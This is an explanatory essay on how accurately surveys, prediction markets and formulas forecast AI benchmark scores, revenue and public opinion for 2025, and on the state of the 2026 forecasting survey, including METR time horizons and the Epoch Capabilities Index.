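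Late forecasts were not always accurate, however. On RE-Bench, the community forecast in Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2024) fell to 0.933, further from the result than the earlier 1.25. This may be because hardly anyone published RE-Bench scores. A commenter on Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved* had put Gemini 2.5 Pro's score at only about 0.7.

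Manifold's FrontierMath market had 113 traders by late 2025, eight times as many as in February, and they gave a 57% chance to a score below 35%. This was too pessimistic, whereas the February traders had been too optimistic. Forecasting was difficult partly because traders had to guess whose scores the organisers would accept. Two traders argued at length about whether OpenAI's self-reported score of 32% should count.

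The OSWorld forecast on Metaculus rose only slightly, from 70.8% in February 2025 to 72.3% in June, with one more forecaster. In this case, the early forecast was about as good as the later one.

### The Harvard student group

Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, which had contributed the Metaculus questions of March 2024, also posted its own copies of the survey's questions on the site, open only from 9 to 17 February 2025. Because nobody could change an answer after that, these forecasts allow a fairer comparison with the survey than the Metaculus questions that stayed open longer.

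Ten people answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025). Their combined median was 94.2%, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of a score between 90.5% and 96.9%. The actual best score, from Claude Opus 4.5, was far below that range. It was 13.3 points below the median, a difference of about 66 solved issues, and this error was nearly twice the survey's error of 7.1 points.

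The group was also very optimistic on RE-Bench. Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2025) gives a median of 1.45, with a middle half from 1.20 to 1.65, so the result of 1.13 again fell below the range. Metaculus' *Harvard's AI Safety Student Team* lists the group's other forecasts, including a median of 72.5% for FrontierMath, which was 32 points too high, and 81.2% for Cybench, which was almost exactly right.

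The group's average error across SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and FrontierMath was 15.3 points, compared with 9.3 for the survey. Its Cybench forecast was the best of any made that winter, but the group expected very high scores on every benchmark, so it was bound to do well on the one that the survey's median underestimated most.

The group's forecasts were more accurate than the survey's on the questions that weren't about benchmarks. The group forecast $18.2 billion for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the survey's median was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. The group also expected 1.24% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the top national problem, while the survey forecast 2% and the result was 0.625%. A group of ten people is too small to show whether this was skill.

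### A forecast from a formula

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, published in February 2025, predicts scores on three of the survey's benchmarks without relying on anyone's judgement about the coming year. It estimates a model's general ability from its release date, then predicts its benchmark scores from that estimate.

That measure comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to give each model an Elo rating, the kind used in chess. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

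The researchers fitted a line to the ratings of leading models against their release dates, then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score. To forecast January 2026, they extended the line to that month and converted the expected rating into a score. One advantage of using ratings is that many models have them, while only a few had scores on difficult agent benchmarks.

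Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best model today is rated 1,300 and solves half the tasks on a benchmark, which is log-odds of 0. The top rating rises by 100 points a year, and every 50 points add 1 to the log-odds. In a year the best model will be rated 1,400, its log-odds will be 2, and its score will be:

1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 88%

The researchers made two forecasts each for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, one for low elicitation and one for high, because a score also depends on the effort put into getting good work out of a model with scaffolds, tools and prompts. For low elicitation on SWE-bench Verified, they used 17 models they had run with their own simple scaffold. For high elicitation, they used strong results other teams had submitted to the public leaderboard. Only the high-elicitation forecast is comparable with the survey, which asked about the best score by any system.

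For SWE-bench Verified in January 2026, the method forecast 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. The high forecast was 6.1 points too high, slightly better than the survey's 7.1. For Cybench, the method forecast 55% and 66%. The higher figure was 16 points too low, compared with 20 for the survey. The researchers noted that the two Cybench forecasts were close together and suggested that few teams had yet put much effort into the benchmark. If so, the "high" forecast reflected only moderate elicitation.

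On RE-Bench the formula did much worse than the survey. Its forecast was 0.73 and the result was 1.13, while the survey's median was off by only 0.03. The researchers had warned that their model did not account for systems using far more computing power while working on a task, which matters a great deal on RE-Bench because repeated attempts improve scores. Survey respondents could at least take reasoning models like o3 into account.

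On two of the three benchmarks, the formula did about as well as several hundred people, even though it used no information about o3's significance or which companies were competing on coding. Three benchmarks are too few to show which method forecasts better.

The same method also forecast that SWE-bench Verified would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. That was about right, since the record was still near 81% in February and Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April. The accuracy was partly luck, because the record was well below the forecast curve in February and a single model then made up the whole difference.

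In February 2025, the 13 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) had a median date of September 2025, about seven months too early, although their interquartile range extended to July 2026. That median doesn't fit with the 79.8% score that five other Metaculus users forecast for the end of 2025. With groups this small, the site's forecast can depend on who answers and when.

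### AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year. The best score was 74.5%. The scenario started from 72%, according to the AI Futures Project, so it predicted a gain of 13 points, and the actual gain was 2.5. The record did not reach 85% until at least seven months after the predicted date.

This was a worse miss than the survey's, even though AI 2027 was forecasting only a few months ahead. A straight line from the best qualifying score at the end of December 2024, 62%, to the survey's forecast of 88% passes through 75% at mid-year, almost exactly the actual score. Respondents didn't give a mid-year forecast, though, and many may have expected most of the gain to come late in the year.

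AI 2027's 85% isn't cleanly comparable with the survey forecast, because the scenario describes a single course of events in detail and its figure need not be the middle of anybody's range. The scenario also isn't independent evidence about how forecasters think, because Eli Lifland worked on both it and the survey. The AI Futures Project notes that the two errors are similar, and estimates that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures as a whole ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Revenue was an exception, as AI 2027 predicted $18 billion a year for OpenAI and the actual figure was about $20 billion.

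### Extending the trend

The cheapest rival is to assume that a benchmark will keep rising as it has been. On OSWorld, that meant about 43% for the end of 2025 if the record kept gaining points at its 2024 rate, or about 69% if it kept doubling. A third option is to extend the log-odds, which cannot take a score past 100%. They rose from −1.97 in April 2024 to −1.13 about eight months later, a gain of 0.84, which is 1.27 in a year:

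−1.13 + 1.27 = 0.14, which is a score of about 54%

The survey's median of 60% was closer to the final score of 72.6% than two of these three extrapolations were. The third, doubling, was closer still, but it would have been an odd rule to trust because it puts the score above 100% by May 2026.

The same exercise gives a very inaccurate forecast for SWE-bench Verified. Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?* lists the record as 49% in October 2024 and about 62.2% in December. Adding points at that rate would take the record past 100% by June 2025, and extending the trend in log-odds gives about 98% for the end of the year. That is 17 points too high, more than twice the survey's error. Two months of data are too few to establish a trend, because the slope depends entirely on a burst of new systems in December.

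## Whether experts forecast better than other respondents

The survey's medians gave every respondent the same weight. If experts forecast better than others, the organisers could have got more accurate answers by giving their forecasts more weight. Whether experts do forecast better depends on who counts as one. Someone may have worked in AI for years, have a record of accurate forecasts, or be well known for their views on AI, and many people have only one of these. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that even specialists are often poor forecasters in their own field, and that skill at forecasting one subject does not necessarily carry over to another.

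### Years of experience

The survey asked how many years of professional or academic experience people had in AI. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues wrote that the background questions would help them learn which groups had forecast best, including whether AI experts had forecast better than non-experts. They also charted the forecasts on each question by experience group, but nobody knew yet which forecasts were right.

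The organisers have the data to compare accuracy by experience, but the promised comparison has yet to appear. Neither Epoch AI's analysis of the results nor Eli Lifland's post about them includes it, so it is still an open question whether the experienced respondents did better.

Years of experience would be a crude measure of relevant expertise. Someone who has built shopping recommendations for eight years would report the same experience as someone who has trained language models for eight years. A person who had tested computer-using agents for a year might know more about OSWorld than either of them.

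### How the leaderboard scored people

The leaderboard ranks 413 respondents. Lifland chose the scoring method, but neither his post nor Epoch AI's analysis explains it. Epoch AI reports that scores ran from about −6 to 2, with higher scores better, and that large groups of respondents averaged close to zero on the benchmark questions. These figures would fit a relative score, which measures how much better or worse someone did than the other forecasters.

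Metaculus uses a relative score of this kind, the peer score. It depends on how much probability each forecaster gave to the answer that turned out to be right. In Nadia's imaginary example, the best score was 66%. Suppose her forecast put a 2% chance on the one-point range around 66%, while two other people put 1% and 0.25% on it. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −3.91, −4.61 and −5.99. Nadia's score is her own logarithm minus the average of the other two:

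−3.91 − (−4.61 − 5.99) / 2 = 1.39

The other two people score 0.35 and −1.73. Apart from rounding, the three scores add up to zero, because one forecaster can gain only if others lose. Metaculus also multiplies the scores by 100. If the third person had given the right answer only a 0.01% chance, their score would have been −4.95. A few confident mistakes can therefore put the worst scores much further below zero than the best scores are above it, which is the pattern on the survey's leaderboard. Other scoring rules could also produce this pattern.

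The organisers would have needed an extra assumption to use this rule, because most respondents gave only a central estimate, which doesn't show how they would spread their probability. Nearly all respondents appear on the leaderboard, so a central estimate was evidently enough to get a score. The organisers may have assumed a standard spread for people who gave no interval, or scored only the distance between the central estimate and the result.

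The choice of scoring rule can change which forecaster ranks higher. Suppose Ben misses by 8 points on each of five benchmarks, while Clara misses by 2 points on four of them and by 30 on the fifth. Clara has the smaller average error, 7.6 points compared with Ben's 8. But if the rule squares each error before averaging, Ben does much better, with a score of 64 compared with Clara's score of about 183.

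### The respondents whose ranks are public

The two write-ups give ranks for five people. The last column of the table compares each of them with the others who answered in the same period, either before or after the o3 announcement.

| Respondent | Known for | Rank among all 413 | Rank among early or late respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra | Research on AI forecasting | 3rd | 1st or 2nd of 138 before o3 |
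| Jonas Vollmer | AI Futures Project | 10th | 8th of 275 after o3 |
| Peter Wildeford | Forecasting record | 14th | 12th of 275 after o3 |
| Thomas Larsen | AI Futures Project | 16th | 14th of 275 after o3 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI Futures Project | 41st | 8th of 138 before o3 |

The write-ups don't include Cotra's and Wildeford's ranks in the last column, but they can be inferred from the other ranks. Five people rank between Vollmer and Larsen both overall and among the late respondents, so all five, including Wildeford, must have answered late. Only two of the nine people above Vollmer answered early, and Cotra was one of them, since she entered her forecasts on 13 December.

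If ranks were random, the chance that five particular people would all finish in the top 41 would be about 1 in 100,000. But AI Digest named only people who had opted in, so these five are not a random sample of experts. People presumably had to opt in before they knew their scores, but those who expected to do well were probably more willing to be named.

The write-ups then narrowed the group further. Epoch AI mentions Cotra and Wildeford as examples of respondents with "serious forecasting credentials". Ryan Greenblatt also published his forecasts, but neither write-up gives his rank. Lifland gives the ranks of all participating AI Futures Project staff who agreed to be named, so he did not leave out low scorers from that group, but his anonymous colleagues could have finished anywhere.

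Answering late was also an advantage. Of the 41 people in roughly the top tenth, 33 answered after the o3 announcement (12% of late respondents) and 8 before it (6% of early respondents). FrontierMath probably explains much of this difference, because early respondents' forecasts for it were much too low. Late respondents may also have been better forecasters. Kokotajlo, who answered early, was in the top 6% of early respondents and the top 10% overall.

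Cotra's third place is the most impressive of the five because she did not know about o3. She calls her benchmark forecasts "somewhat too bullish", but a forecaster can be too high every time and still be closer than most people. For example, a hypothetical forecaster who predicted 90% on SWE-bench Verified, 88% on Cybench and 78% on OSWorld would have been too high on all three, by an average of 6.8 points. The survey's medians for the same benchmarks missed by an average of 13.2 points, mostly because two of them were too low.

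Her revenue forecast probably didn't hurt her much, for a similar reason. Her figure of about $17 billion was slightly closer to the result than the median respondent's $16 billion, though she describes her forecast as a complete failure.

The AI Futures Project staff were also optimistic about benchmarks. Lifland writes that they did particularly well on Cybench, where scores rose faster than the median respondent expected. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench; all three had expected more progress on those benchmarks than there was. General optimism about AI would explain both the good and the bad results.

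It doesn't explain as easily why they also did well on public concern about AI, where the median forecast was too high. That looks more like good judgement about that question. Their result there also suggests that the leaderboard covered more than the five benchmarks, in which case a high rank doesn't only reflect skill at forecasting benchmarks.

Wildeford has the strongest forecasting record of the five. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419*, he came first out of 2,975 participants in the blog's 2025 forecasting contest with Metaculus, and he regularly finishes in about the top 20. His 14th place in the survey suggests that some of this skill carried over to AI benchmarks, though he is only one person. Ranking well one year also doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts the next. In Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, written with ten months of 2026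 left, Cotra says her software engineering forecasts for that year already feel much too conservative.

### Respondents with short and long timelines

The write-ups give average scores for only one pair of groups, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later. Epoch AI compared the two groups' scores on the five benchmarks.

| Expected date of HLMI | Mean score | Median score |
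|---|---|---|
| 2030 or earlier | −0.014 | +0.023 |
| After 2030 | +0.059 | +0.088 |

People with longer timelines did slightly better, with a difference in means of 0.073. Epoch AI's statistical test gave a p-value of 0.39, which means that if the groups were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.085 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.09 to +0.24, so people with longer timelines may have been somewhat better forecasters or slightly worse ones.

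Epoch AI doesn't say whether it repeated the test after the organisers raised the OSWorld result, which adds to the uncertainty. The higher score probably helped people who expected HLMI by 2030, since they tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, and it could have narrowed or even reversed the gap.

This comparison is relevant to a remark by Lifland, who notes that the median respondent expected HLMI in 2030 and that the median benchmark forecasts were about right. He says this "would naively indicate" that the world is roughly on track for HLMI in 2030.

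People who expected HLMI in 2030 forecast the benchmarks no better than people who did not, so accurate benchmark forecasts don't support the 2030 date. Someone who expected HLMI in 2040 could use their own group's scores to argue just as well that the world is on track for 2040.

Evidence should change a belief only if it is more likely on one view than on another. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to HLMI by 2030. If the 2025 benchmark scores had a 30% chance of occurring whether or not HLMI was coming by 2030, the estimate should stay at 50%. Had the scores been 30% likely on the first view and 25% likely on the second, it should rise only a little:

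0.30 / (0.30 + 0.25) = 55%

The two groups may also disagree about how much high benchmark scores mean for real work. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench tasks are very "clean", with quick feedback and little parallel work, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. A correct forecast of 1.1 on RE-Bench doesn't show how much that difference matters.

Lifland's reasoning would also give a different date if applied to revenue. Respondents forecast only about half the actual revenue, which would naively suggest that HLMI will arrive before 2030. The benchmark results are evidence against the view in late 2024 that AI progress had stalled, but they don't help much in choosing between 2030 and 2040 for HLMI.

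The Forecasting Research Institute looked for a similar link in its 2022 tournament, between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about existential risks by 2100, such as human extinction. The correlations were all close to zero. These beliefs were about risk rather than the date of HLMI, but the result is another reason to doubt that accurate one-year forecasts show who is right about the distant future.

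### Why five benchmarks can't rank groups well

Epoch AI's test accounts only for chance differences in who was in each group. It treats the five benchmark results as fixed, but they could have come out differently, and that could have changed which group did better.

If two groups were equally good at forecasting, with each having a 50% chance of being closer on any benchmark, and the benchmarks were independent, there would be a 37.5% chance that one group or the other was closer on at least four of the five. There would be about a 6% chance that one group was closer on all five, so even that result would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

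The benchmarks aren't independent, which makes the problem worse. One strong model can raise several records at once and so help the more optimistic group on all of them. If the groups' results on any two benchmarks have a correlation of r, then n benchmarks give about as much information about average performance as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, the five benchmarks are worth fewer than two:

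5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1.7

The Cybench results depended heavily on when one model was released. If Claude Opus 4.5 had come out in January 2026 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 60% had remained the record, the survey's median of 62% would have been only 2 points too high. A forecast of 88% would have been 28 points too high instead of 6, and Cybench might have been one of the AI Futures Project staff's worst results instead of one of their best.

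More respondents would not solve this, because there would still be only five outcomes.

A comparison by years of experience would have the same problem, and only about 60 respondents had more than five years of experience. If about 400 people took part in the timelines test and split evenly between the two groups, the p-value implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of roughly 0.85. With that much variation, the average scores of the experienced respondents and everyone else would have to differ by about 0.23 to be statistically significant, which is three times the gap between the timeline groups, so a modest advantage for experienced people could easily go undetected.

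### Experts and superforecasters in other studies

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, specialists forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate across the 38 resolved questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Members of the educated public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. On AI, the specialists did better than the superforecasters. They gave the actual outcomes on four measures of progress an average probability of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%. One of these outcomes was a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Specialists gave it a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. But specialists were also more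 optimistic about climate technology, where optimism was a mistake. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. The specialists' better results on AI may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about the technology they work on.

An earlier experiment gives some evidence that AI researchers also learn from their mistakes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, tracked forecasts of scores on MATH and other benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. AI researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first, with actual scores near the top of the range they had thought possible. By the second year, the AI researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated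 progress. Familiarity with AI may have helped the researchers adjust their expectations sooner, although the experiment covered only a few benchmarks over two years, so the difference could be luck.

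## The survey for the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project and AI Digest closed their second survey on 25 January 2026. According to Eli Lifland's announcement, its questions about the state of AI on 31 December 2026 cover benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and "uplift" (how much AI speeds up people's work). Respondents could again skip any question, and Lifland again decides the correct answers.

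The organisers don't seem to have published the number of respondents or the median forecasts. The best public evidence of what people expected is Manifold's matching markets and the forecasts Ajeya Cotra posted on 14 January. Three of the markets show how the questions changed. They cover an index that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, the growth of METR's "time horizon", and a YouGov poll about the benefits and drawbacks of AI.

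### What became of the five benchmarks

A year-ahead forecast is only interesting if the score has room to rise, and four of the five benchmarks from the 2025 survey have little room left. The SWE-bench Verified record is 96.0%, so a forecast for the end of 2027 could be at most four points too low. The record on the revised OSWorld has also passed 90%, and Cybench, at 82%, was nearly saturated when the 2026 survey opened.

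Scores rose fastest on FrontierMath. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* lists the records in December 2025 as 40.7% on Tiers 1–3 and 18.8% on the harder Tier 4. By 16 June 2026, when Tier 4 was about a year old, traders gave a 99% chance that each record would reach at least 80% during the year, which suggests that both already had.

RE-Bench is the only one of the five benchmarks that could still support a year-ahead forecast, because its final score for 2025 was well below the estimated maximum. But somebody would have to run all seven tasks on the leading models.

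The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the ceiling of a single benchmark by combining 37 benchmarks into one open-ended score. Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as models approach the maximum score on the old ones. The units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150, without error margins, so these two models evidently fix the scale. But a score implies results on particular benchmarks. Cotra estimated that an index of 169 corresponds to about 85% on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3.

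### METR's time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can do, measured by how long they take a human expert. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because benchmark percentages are hard to relate to real work. RE-Bench remains in use as part of the task set.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an AI system's 50% time horizon. METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and for most tasks defines the length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. The AI system attempts each task six times. METR then fits an S-shaped curve that gives the system's chance of success at any task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%.

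A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works, and AI systems usually finish several times faster. A system with that horizon also doesn't have a 50% chance of solving each two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR's human experts were new to each task, as a new hire would be, so someone who knew the project would probably be quicker.

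The survey question asks for the doubling time, the number of months it takes the record horizon to double. The record in January 2026 was 4 hours 49 minutes, or 4.82 hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. Suppose it reaches 24 hours a year later. The number of doublings is:

log₂(24 / 4.82) = 2.32

A horizon that doubles 2.32 times in twelve months has a doubling time of 5.2 months. With a doubling time of three months, it would double four times and reach 77 hours. With seven months, METR's original estimate for the trend since 2019, it would reach only about 16 hours.

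According to a comment on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, the organisers actually take every model that set a record in the twelve months up to the latest record, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release date. One fluke measurement therefore affects the result less than it would if they compared only the first and last values, but the starting values still matter a good deal. If the January record had been 6 hours, a rise to 24 hours would be exactly two doublings, with a doubling time of 6 months.

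METR (2026) released a larger task set, Time Horizon 1.1, on 29 January, four days after the survey closed, and re-estimated 14 models. A Manifold trader noticed that the new estimates for late 2025 were higher, which makes later growth look slower. Under the rules, the organisers must switch to an updated task set if it is a clear successor of comparable difficulty, so respondents may have forecast growth from the old estimates but be scored on the new ones.

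Asking about the doubling time was still a sensible choice. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

However, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are barely easier for AI than tasks taking 30, so models pass through that range quickly. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models had passed that range well before 2026, which is a reason for caution about extending growth rates from the years when they were crossing it.

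On 8 March 2026, Manifold's prices implied a median doubling time of about 3.9 months. Traders gave an 18% chance that it would be under three months and a 5% chance that it would be over seven. They expected roughly the recent pace to continue. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January release, estimated that pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027.

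### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts through the year

Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, has revisited her forecasts for 2026 twice. In January, her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon was 24 hours, and her 20th percentile was 15 hours. Her 80th percentile was around 40 hours "in reality", though she thought METR would be unable to measure a time horizon that long.

She had mostly extended the trend. The horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which would put it at somewhat under 20 hours, and she added a few hours in case the recent speed-up was real.

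Claude Opus 4.6 came out less than a month later with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In March, Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she no longer found it very plausible that AI would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. Her new guess was more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. That would mean a doubling time of about 2.7 months, and Manifold's traders gave the range containing that figure an 18% chance.

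The measurement behind this change of mind was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end would mean the record had hardly moved since Opus 4.5, and the upper end that it had doubled almost four times in under three months. METR had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and for many of them it had only estimated how long a human would take. Cotra gave more weight to the results on these tasks. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 at least once, and four of them reliably.

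She also doubted that the measure would keep its meaning. A team can easily divide a month-long project but would find it almost impossible to split an hour of debugging. If most long projects are bundles of shorter ones, a system that handles 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, and its horizon would rise sharply without a matching gain in ability. She thought this would probably not fully work, because dividing a large project cleanly is itself hard.

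In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra's January median was already above that threshold. By 16 June, Manifold's traders gave a 96% chance that the horizon would exceed 20 hours in 2026.

Other forecasters made a similar mistake in the spring. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts expected the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a system completes four times in five, to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours and the public expected 3. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, so the experts' forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months, in effect a return to the old trend.

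Cotra's January post also included forecasts for ten tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of the five easier tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of doing each of the five harder ones. In August she reviewed the tasks in Planned Obsolescence (2026), giving their status as of the 13th.

| Area | Easier task | By 13 August | Harder task | By 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
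| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Slay the Spire 2, like a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | A child's birthday party | Unclear | A wedding with 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute story | Close | A ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
| Game design | A passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | A game as good as an admired classic | Not done |
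| Mathematics | The hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Done | A paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

Her percentages implied that AI would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by 31 December. With four and a half months to go, it had completed about three of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the Olympiad, and others had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions. It is unclear whether the journal paper task counts as complete, because some people doubted that AI could explain its results well enough to write the paper alone.

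Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. This figure is rough. Two AI models, Fable and Sol, did much of the checking and sometimes disagreed. For example, Fable judged that a birthday party had probably happened without anyone documenting it, but Sol did not, and Cotra sided with Sol. She also notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to suit AI.

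### Where the questions stand in early December

The organisers will resolve the questions using the values as of 31 December, so the latest values below are not final. The table gives Cotra's forecast where she made one on the same measure.

| Question | Value in January | Forecast | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of METR's horizon | Record of 4 h 49 min | 3.9 months (Manifold, 8 March) | 3.7 months, on records up to February |
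| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 (Cotra); 174 (Manifold, 19 April) | At least 166 |
| Annualised revenue | $30.4 billion | $110 billion (Cotra) | Above $55 billion by early April, without xAI |
| YouGov balance of opinion | −11 points | −14 points (Manifold, 19 April) | Depends on a poll from July or later |
| Uplift | n/a | n/a | Progress at Anthropic about twice as fast as before |

**Time horizon.** The 3.7 months is a trader's calculation of what the answer would be if METR had published nothing after Opus 4.6, but METR has published a good deal since. Its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*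 (2026), METR added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

Lifland may have to decide whether the new task set is comparable with the old one, much as he did with OSWorld in 2025. If the added tasks are harder for AI than older tasks of the same length, the new horizons will be shorter and the doubling time could change. He may also count models released in 2026 that METR evaluates after the new year, so the answer could take some weeks.

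**Capabilities index.** Cotra's 169 was close to a straight-line forecast, since the record stood at 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. The line has held up well. By Epoch AI's figures, the record rose from 155 in December 2025 to 162 in June 2026, a rate of 15 points a year. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, then gives 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the top places, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

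Traders on Manifold had expected more. Prices in the market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* implied a median of 174 on 19 April, up from 172 on 25 March. Extending Epoch AI's long-run trend of 14 points a year from last December gives about 170. Epoch AI recalculates the scores, and has put GPT-5.6 Sol at both 161 and 162, so a difference of a point or so may not mean much. A high score doesn't guarantee that a model can do useful work. Hong tested six models, including the two leaders, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

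**Revenue.** Cotra's median forecast for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $110 billion, and her 80th percentile was $300 billion. She called the median roughly a fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times her starting figure of $30.5 billion.

Her median looks more likely to be too low than too high. MarketScale, citing Forbes, reports annualised revenue above $25 billion for OpenAI in late February and above $30 billion for Anthropic in early April. Epoch AI had estimated growth of 3.4 times a year at OpenAI and 10 times at Anthropic, with the two companies level at about $43 billion each in August. Continuing both trends to December gives:

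43 × 3.4^(1/3) + 43 × 10^(1/3) = 65 + 93 = $158 billion

Epoch AI warns that growth this fast often slows, and both companies had indicated internally that they expected less in 2026 than the trends imply. But even $55 billion in April would only have to double to reach $110 billion.

The total will also depend on accounting. Epoch AI explains that when customers buy access through a cloud provider, OpenAI counts only its own share of the payment, while Anthropic counts all of it. SpaceX has also bought xAI, which may make xAI's revenue harder to isolate.

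**Uplift.** The most direct recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports the assessment's central estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. If it accounted for 60%, for example, AI alone would have made progress about 1.6 times as fast.

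Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public index scores fit a speed-up at Anthropic, whose best score rose from 150 in November 2025 to 162 in June 2026, or about 23 points a year. Some of that rise was Anthropic catching up with OpenAI, though, and the overall record did not accelerate in the same way.

**Public opinion.** The YouGov question is about the share of Americans who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, minus the share who think the opposite. The last result before the survey was −11 points. In Manifold's market *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*, the implied median was about −14 on 19 April, the same as in early March.

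The organisers will resolve the question only if there is a poll from the second half of 2026. A February poll by YouGov (2026) is too early and used a different question, but it found more Americans expecting AI to harm the economy than to help it. The wording of such polls matters a lot. Cotra based her forecast of +4 on a poll by David Shor in which optimists outnumbered pessimists by 4.4 points, while YouGov's question gave −11 at about the same time.
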